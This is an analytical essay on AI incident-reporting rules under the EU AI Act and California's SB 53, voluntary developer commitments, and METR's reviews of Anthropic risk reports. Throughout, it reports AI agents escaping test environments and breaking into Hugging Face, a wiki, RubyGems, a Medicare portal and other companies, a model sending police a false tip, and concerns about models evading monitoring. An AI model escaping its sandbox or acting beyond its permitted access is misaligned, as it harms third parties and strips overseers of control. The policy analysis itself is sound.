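Lawyers disagree about the exemption for testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. In his view, a model that breaks out by accident has hardly been "put into service". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters also concludes that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules. He considers it the most consequential AI security incident so far, so on this reading the rules didn't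 cover the incident where they were most needed.

The Commission takes a middle position. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, so the Act would apply in its case.

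The wording of the exemption gives that view some support. As MLex (2026) explains, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is uncertain whether a test counts as real-world testing if it was meant to stay in a sealed environment and didn't. An escaped agent is acting on real systems, but "real-world testing" normally means testing that a developer plans, and OpenAI didn't plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

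Two other arguments lead to the same result. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a trade association's commentary, points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI would presumably reply that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible, as TNW reports it has stated. The Act has no rule for dividing an incident between a covered model and one that may not be covered. The second argument applies even to the research model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

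Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. On the Commission's reading, whether an incident must be reported depends on where the damage falls. If the same agents had broken into an American company with no European customers, the AI Office would have had a weaker claim to a report, even though the failure at OpenAI would have been identical and the next target might have been in the EU. A near escape that a developer stopped in time would also go unreported.

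It is equally unclear which incidents count as serious. The harms in the Act's definition, listed at the start, don't include a cybersecurity breach that causes no further damage. The code sets a deadline for reporting such breaches, but it is voluntary. The agents on the wiki left about 18,000 posts but stole nothing, and TNW observes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, since the one incident the company clearly reported is also the worst one known.

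OpenAI's report on Hugging Face doesn't settle the legal argument, since a company may file as a precaution or because it expects the regulator to find out. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so OpenAI had almost no chance of keeping it secret. By contrast, outside researchers uncovered the RubyGems activity months after it happened. This pattern fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which the chance of discovery matters as much as the fine. But three incidents at one company are too few to prove it, and the Hugging Face breach was much more serious than the other two.

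### On time, but with the definition unsettled

The EU ended the penalty-free year for general-purpose AI models on schedule, even though the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, including those on these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records that the EU had procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines in force by 10 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

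By late November, no public account had described a fine or a finding that a developer had broken the rules. Less than four months is too short a time to conclude much from this. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it under another digital law in December 2023.

The AI Office's use of the year is the weaker part of the record. A period without fines is a good time to settle borderline questions, because a company risks little by asking whether an escape from a test counts. The office produced a form but no clear public answer on whether incidents in testing count or what makes an incident serious. Perhaps nobody brought it the right cases. All three incidents in the table took place during the rule's first year, but the office may not have known about the wiki or RubyGems incidents at the time. It may also have answered companies privately,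 which wouldn't help anyone else.

A rough calculation shows how much an unclear definition can cost. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion hides an agent's escape, and that the truth has a 10% chance of coming out. If the duty to report were clear, the most it could expect to pay on average would be 10% of €600 million, or €60 million. Now suppose its lawyers think there is a 50% chance that the Act covers the test and, separately, a 50% chance that the harm was serious enough. The figure falls to €15 million. Waiving fines removes the whole deterrent for a year, while the unclear definition removes three-quarters of it for as long as it lasts. (Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum, which shrinks both figures in the same proportion.)

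The RubyGems incident supports the same conclusion. In mid-September, six weeks after fines became available, the incident was public but OpenAI still hadn't filed a formal report. It isn't clear that starting enforcement a year earlier would have changed that, since OpenAI could have made the same arguments about what the law covered.

With its full powers, the AI Office could have demanded documents on security in spring 2026, before the summer's breaches, and might have found weak test environments. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, warned in October that leading developers had inadequate security practices and that many incidents might be going unreported. Losing the chance to investigate such problems earlier is a real drawback of suspending investigative powers along with fines. The EU could have let the AI Office demand information from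 the first day and waived only the penalties for honest mistakes.

Supporters of full enforcement want more than fines. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks them to support every enforcement measure, up to removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves. GovAI adds that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons among developers. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November, after the penalty-free year had ended, that companies still decide how, when and what to report after a breakout.

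### A postponement and a lenient first cycle

Relief elsewhere in the same law did not end on schedule. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are part of regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duty in Article 73 to report serious incidents involving these systems depends on the same rules, so in practice its deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days don't yet apply to anyone.

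This is a postponement rather than a penalty-free year, because companies have no duty in the meantime. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects older applicants in spring 2027, Article 73 won't require its developer to tell the authorities. Discrimination law will still apply, but enforcing it will depend on someone noticing the discrimination and complaining.

The two dates probably fared differently partly because the rules for general-purpose models needed only the Commission and a code that already existed, while the high-risk rules depended on late technical standards and on authorities in each member state. Uuk's newsletter reported in autumn 2025 that the European standards bodies had taken exceptional measures to speed up their work. Delaying enforcement for general-purpose models would also have been harder to defend than postponing a start date, because companies' duties already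 applied and would have remained unenforceable for even longer.

The Commission has at least begun to use the extra time. In September 2025 it published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting form (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), long before anyone would have to file. For another high-risk duty, an assessment of how a system affects people's fundamental rights, it asked organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the form. Developers of general-purpose models got their form only after their duty had started.

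California offers a third variation, in climate reporting. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions starting in 2026, and sets fines of up to $500,000 a year. In December 2024 the California Air Resources Board, which enforces the law, said it would not penalise incomplete reports in the first cycle if companies made a good-faith effort to keep all the relevant data. Companies could base their first report on information they already had or were already collecting.

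| Arrangement | What companies were spared | Duty in the meantime | Planned end | Ended as planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Investigations, orders and fines | Yes | 2 August 2026 | Yes, except for models released before August 2025, which have until August 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The duties themselves | No | August 2026 for most | No, moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |
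| California's SB 253 | Penalties for incomplete first reports | Yes | After the 2026 reports | Too early to tell, as the next reports are due in 2027 |

The Californian waiver is the narrowest of the three and probably the easiest to defend. It excuses only a defect in the report, and because it requires companies to keep their data, the regulator can ask for the missing figures later. It also applies to a particular filing, so a company knows which report it covers. The EU's date left more doubt about an incident that happened before 2 August and became known afterwards, as the wiki takeover did. But the board announced the Californian waiver as a published policy, and could extend it by issuing another.

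SB 253 itself gives companies longer leniency on the figures that are hardest to calculate, the emissions of their suppliers and customers. Companies start reporting these in 2027, and until 2030 the board can penalise them only for failing to file. The law also protects a company from penalties for errors in these figures if it had a reasonable basis for the figures and disclosed them in good faith. An AI law could treat estimates of a model's dangerous capabilities the same way, penalising developers for failing to report but not for honest estimates that turn out to be wrong.

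## How candid were AI developers' reports on capabilities and risks?

AI developers were reporting without penalties long before the EU's no-penalty year began. From July 2023, the leading companies made public promises to governments about what they would disclose, which no authority could fine them for breaking. California introduced fines for some of the same failures in January 2026. The period in between shows what developers disclosed when they risked little more than their reputations.

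### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as helping with biological weapons, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

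At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would state the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and how the company would stay below them. Companies could leave out details that would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information. Four more companies signed later. By spring 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, so eight of the 20 signatories had none.

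Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the earlier promises in more detail. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items and looked for evidence published by each of the 16 companies by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an item if its own documents showed it had kept that promise, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the team then settled the rest.

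The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Some of those ten mainly build products on other companies' models, so promises such as protecting model weights were a poor fit for them.

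The differences between items are more useful for judging candour.

| What a company had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reported its model's capabilities | 16 |
| It reported uses for which the model was unsuitable | 15 |
| It shared information with other companies | 9 |
| It belonged to a forum that shared information on risks | 7 |
| It shared non-public information with a government | 2 |
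| Its tests covered every kind of danger named in the commitments | 2 |

Every company reported what its model could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities are a selling point. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, got no point for reporting its model's limitations. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score for that commitment was about 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the individual scores it describes.

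A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security in public. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The researchers also credited Meta for its work with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

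The scores therefore measure how much companies published, not whether they held back bad news. They also can't show how penalties would have changed reporting, because no company faced any. But they show that relying on reputation produced very uneven reporting, even among companies that had made the same promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues blame this unevenness partly on the White House, which wrote vague commitments and set up no way to monitor them.

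### Late and missing model reports

Developers usually publish a capability report, known as a model card or system card, when they release a model. In 2025 several reports came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model.

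These delays matter because people were already using the models. Anyone deciding whether to build a product on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks had to do so without Google's account of its safety tests. The companies' explanations also show that a voluntary promise let each of them decide for itself whether a release was experimental or a model was at the frontier.

### A questionnaire with a pilot

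The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process comes closest to a trial run for capability reports. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and the OECD then wrote a questionnaire asking developers how they followed the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it in summer 2024. The OECD revised the questions based on their comments, launched the final version in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April.

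The reports came from a very mixed group, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a South Korean school. Reviewing the answers, the OECD found that large technology companies generally described more advanced practices than smaller organisations, for instance in marking AI-generated content. The OECD could not demand evidence for the answers, and developers could choose not to take part, as Meta did.

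A common questionnaire makes it easier to see when a company has skipped a subject, but it doesn't help much if companies describe their procedures in general terms and leave out results. The OECD didn't publish the pilot answers, so outsiders can't compare them with the final reports. As with the insurers' practice filings, organisers can learn from a pilot how to write better questions without leaving public evidence that it led to better answers.

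### What California has required since January 2026

California's SB 53 made several of the voluntary practices mandatory. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, each company must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects model weights and manages dangers from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

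A developer also has to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public doesn't see the summaries sent to the office.

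The law would settle some but not all of the disputes of 2025. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 needs a report now depends on how much computing power its developer used, not on whether the developer considers it a frontier model. But a developer doesn't have to publish a report if it gives outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it or help develop it. A company that calls its release experimental may still be able to argue that it doesn't need to publish a report, though the argument is weak if paying customers can use the model.

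The $1 million maximum fine covers missing documents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the company's own framework. Penalizing a company for not following its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. If a developer promises 20 specific safeguards and has a 5% chance of failing to carry out each one, it should expect one violation. If it replaces ten of them with statements too vague for anyone to prove it broke them, it should expect half a violation, without having made anything safer.

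Anthropic's response to the law may be an example. It wrote a frontier compliance framework separate from its existing voluntary safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The voluntary policy is still in place, but if Calvin is right, the framework, which is backed by fines, requires less of the company.

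### One company's reports before and after the law

Anthropic's risk reports allow a small before-and-after comparison. In October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect, the company published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the danger that a model might secretly work against people's interests. Anthropic released it "as practice" for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The company asked METR to review the pilot and, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

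By August 2026 the reports had grown considerably. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a 186-page document covering four kinds of danger. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to catch dangerous requests, and therefore revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. This disclosure is a good example of candour because the company hadn't noticed the gap before and outsiders would have struggled to find it.

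The evidence does not show that the fines caused this. Anthropic had planned these reports under its own policy before the law took effect, its models had become more dangerous, and it knew that METR would read the private version. One company's behaviour is not enough to separate these three explanations. Wang and colleagues' scores cover 16 companies but stop a year before the fines began, so they cannot show whether the fines had an effect.

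There is a slightly better hint that practice helped. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged that a new report on sabotage, the subject of the pilot, mostly represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic hadn't practised in the same way on the risk that AI would automate research and development, and METR found serious problems there. This fits the European dry run, in which practice with one kind of report didn't prevent problems with another. However, automated research may just be a harder subject.

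### What METR saw that the public didn't

METR's reviews offer a rare chance to compare what a developer told the public with what it knew. In all three reviews below, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but had doubts about how the company had reached or presented its conclusion.

| Part of Anthropic's report | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
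| Automated research, February 2026 | Risk very low | The report's evidence didn't establish this |
| Misaligned models, August 2026 | Risk low | Risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Risk low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The February report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field also supported it. These are mostly failures of quality, and the miscounted answer looks more like carelessness than concealment, but a reader without access to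 the survey couldn't detect such an error.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

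The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out the doubt. This omission mattered because Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by July 15.

California probably couldn't have punished wording like this under SB 53. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic could cite its central estimate and METR's agreement that the risk of a catastrophe was low.

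In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

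This is the clearest sign that redactions made the company look better, but it doesn't show why Anthropic withheld the examples. Even a very candid company might not publish a detailed account of what its monitoring missed, because the details could help someone evade it.

### Redactions and the limits of access

METR could publish less of its evidence when it examined Anthropic more deeply. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither and that their conclusions didn't change. In a separate and much deeper assessment, METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They used about fifteen staff interviews and a large amount of internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration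 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was wrong at the time, because the estimate describes October and includes later models. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists measures of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but couldn't describe.

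Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had already said that it couldn't publish some safety-relevant information because it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and that it would show this information to evaluators instead. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

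The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is often a description of how it does so, which a competitor could copy. But a developer with nothing to hide would want to redact much the same passages as one hiding how close it had come to a threshold. Readers can't tell the two apart without trusting someone who has seen the originals.

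METR had some independence. It took no payment, controlled its own conclusions and could disclose that redactions had affected its findings. But it had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

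The results probably can't be extended to the whole industry. A company that lets evaluators read its private risk report may well be more candid than one that doesn't, so the gaps METR found at Anthropic could be smaller than those elsewhere. The total number of gaps could also be higher at Anthropic, because it published far more claims for METR to check than a company that writes a short model card.

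### What the law kept from voluntary reporting

SB 53 took much of its form from the reports that companies were already writing.

| Feature | Voluntary reports | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company writes its own | Company writes its own and must follow it |
| Thresholds for danger | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| Model report | Sometimes late or missing | Due by the time of release |
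| Redactions | Company decides | Company decides, but must describe and justify them and keep the original for five years |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they took part |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report to the state | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |

The law made reporting more punctual and added a subject that is important for automated research, because a model can speed up a company's work long before its release. But companies still set the thresholds, chose the methods and controlled most of what the public saw. Insurance regulators similarly found it easier to add questions to insurers' market conduct statements than to publish confidential data.

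The resemblance doesn't prove anchoring, because legislators may have kept the companies' format for lack of a better way to measure these risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. Legislators who wrote a single test into law in 2025 might have chosen a bad one.

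Politics also played a part. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Companies have since promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so outside checks are again voluntary.

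When companies set their own thresholds, they can also change them, which makes their reports harder to compare from one year to the next. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. A developer may have good reasons for such a change, especially when its old tests have become too easy for its models, but readers then can't easily tell how much closer to danger the company has come.

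## What AI developers disclosed about incidents in 2026, and the proposal to limit liability for a year

California's SB 53 lets each developer choose the danger thresholds it uses in its capability reports, but the law defines which incidents a developer must report to the state. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times, and none of these break-ins clearly met that definition.

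### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

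These thresholds are high. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, puts the harm needed for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the billion, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The theft of a model's weights doesn't meet the first part of the definition unless someone gets hurt.

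Developers must report an incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen says these deadlines apply to every frontier developer, not only the large ones.

An incident report can be short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report through the same channel, so the victim of a break-in doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it.

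Nobody can get these reports through a public records request. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, reported that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted. The Office of Emergency Services must submit its first annual summary to the Legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

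Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A company can be fined for failing to report an incident or for making a false statement. It can't be fined simply because its agent broke into someone's server, unless the break-in happened because the company didn't follow its own safety framework.

Companies that stay silent may be hard to catch. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

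Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and essentially California's definition of an incident. Developers will therefore have to report sooner, but not many more kinds of event.

### Why fines may bring in few reports

California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out a lot, including the July breach of Hugging Face, which state officials put below the threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, but California would also have to show that they had deceived OpenAI, that the test wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour, and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

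A developer can't be fined for hiding an event the law doesn't cover, however high the maximum fine is. It could comply fully with SB 53 and file no reports all year while its agents broke into other companies' systems.

The first yearly summary will therefore be easy to misread. If it contains only two or three incidents, the reason could simply be that few events qualified. But supporters of a waiver may conclude that fines scared companies out of reporting, and supporters of tougher enforcement may conclude that the fines were too small.

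A low number would also defeat much of the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

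Ziosi and coauthors also expect California's first choices, including how officials sort incoming information about incidents, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Opponents of a trial period worry about this anchoring problem, but here it arises under a law that had penalties from the start. New York and Illinois settled on nearly the same definition of an incident as California before California had published any summary showing what that definition covers in practice. Michigan and Massachusetts, which CSIS says also have frontier AI bills, could copy it too.

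A narrow definition spares a small state office from sorting through hundreds of trivial failures, and companies know they won't be fined for missing a borderline case. But it also lets companies choose whether to report the most informative events of 2026.

### What came out in 2026, and when

The table lists the main incidents that became public. The last column covers only the reporting duties of AI developers.

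| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When authorities heard | When the public heard | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | Spring | Outside researchers exposed it | Accounts of an EU filing conflict | By early September | Disputed in the EU |
| OpenAI agents use the RubyGems software registry | May | Outside researchers, months later | No formal EU report by mid-September | By mid-September | Disputed in the EU |
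| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI, about a month before it told the government | September | September | No clear duty in the US |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; date unclear | During the summer | Not in California, according to state officials; disputed in the EU |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia's police a false tip | July | Anthropic, after most of two months | About two months after the tip | October 9 | No clear duty in the US |
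| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months later | No clear duty in the US |

Developers have disclosed other cases too. Fortune reported that by October 16, OpenAI had published 19 examples of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Anthropic has also published a detailed report on its own models' breakouts.

The Medicare breach shows how a delay builds up. It happened in June, and the Australian government heard about it in September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, so the breach must have gone unnoticed for one to three months before that.

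A 72-hour deadline would have cut that last month to three days, and California's 15-day deadline would have roughly halved it. Neither would have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed, because both deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI needed better monitoring to notice sooner.

OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. If waiting for the investigation was the only reason for the delay, a waiver of liability would have done little to speed up the report, but a short deadline that allowed incomplete information would have helped a lot. The apology doesn't show whether lawyers also advised caution while the facts were unclear. If they did, a waiver could have helped too.

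When OpenAI did tell the government, it emailed a general inbox for the public. A developer that wants to report an incident still needs to know whom to tell, and a regulator can name a contact for each type of incident without waiving any penalties or liability.

Google waited nearly two months to disclose Gemini's hacks, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The hacks happened during a test that an outside lab was running. A reporting rule needs to make clear whether the developer or the lab has to file the report in such cases. Otherwise, each may leave it to the other.

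In four of the six cases, someone outside the company had found the incident or was already asking about it before the company told the public. The true share of incidents that outsiders find is probably lower, because the table can't include incidents that no outsider noticed and no company disclosed. For the same reason, these cases provide little evidence of how much developers still don't disclose.

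Companies sometimes disclosed a great deal once an incident was known. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR investigate it. Only OpenAI could explain what had gone wrong on its own side, but Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion, so OpenAI had little to lose by admitting it and could benefit from appearing open.

### From a warning to an offer of relief

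The breakouts became so prominent that the White House responded. At the end of September, President Trump set up the task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force, and signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Days later, the Federal Trade Commission raised the possibility of legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Eastland.

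On October 9, after Anthropic had disclosed what its models had done, the task force warned against late disclosure. It threatened consequences without specifying them, and it is unclear what they could have been, since Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout.

The task force adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*; Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began that week, they will end in mid-February 2027.

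The advice to limit liability came on November 12. The task force met the six companies again on December 3, and this time the White House published the results. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

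None of these five commitments concerns incident reports or liability. The auditors could still encourage reporting, because a company is less likely to hide an incident that an outsider may find in its records. However, the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive the first findings a year later.

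### Who would get the relief

The November meeting was private, and accounts of the advice differ on the most important point, whether AI companies would get the relief. The unnamed official who spoke to Eastland said the advice was to give it to them for twelve months and possibly longer.

Reuters relied on a statement in which an administration spokesperson mentioned protecting operators of critical infrastructure from legal consequences when they report attacks and vulnerabilities. The spokesperson also mentioned progress towards national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, but did not connect the legal protection with the developers.

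The think tank CSIS gave a third version in a newsletter that Newsroom America summarised. In this version, agencies should give companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks at least twelve months of flexibility if they voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith. The task force also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication. The account that contrasted most with this came from the French technology site LeMagIT. Its *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the advice as encouraging agencies not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

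Some of these accounts can be reconciled. Hugging Face is an AI company and was also the victim of an AI-driven attack, so relief for either "AI companies" or victims would cover it. OpenAI's position in the same incident was very different, and the accounts conflict on whether the advice would cover a company in that position.

The two readings would also encourage reporting in different ways. Relief for developers reduces the penalty they face for admitting an incident. Relief for victims makes it more likely that someone else will report the break-in first, which raises the developer's risk of being found out. In the self-reporting model described earlier, that higher risk alone could be enough to make a developer report. A waiver limited to victims might therefore do more to make developers report than a waiver for the developers themselves, and developers would remain fully liable.

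The length of the relief is also open, since "twelve months and possibly longer" and "at least twelve months" both set a minimum but no end date.

### Arguments for and against the proposal

The case for relief is strongest for the victims. If an AI agent broke into a bank that had met every security standard in force last year, fining the bank would teach it little, and fear of a fine could delay a warning to other banks with the same weakness. Such warnings are especially valuable now. The CSIS newsletter noted reports that AI-enabled attacks had increased demand for emergency help so much that major security firms were turning some victims away.

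Reducing duplicate reporting would help too. A company dealing with a break-in may have to send similar information to several agencies in different formats, when its security staff have more urgent work to do. But agencies could agree on a single form without relaxing any penalties.

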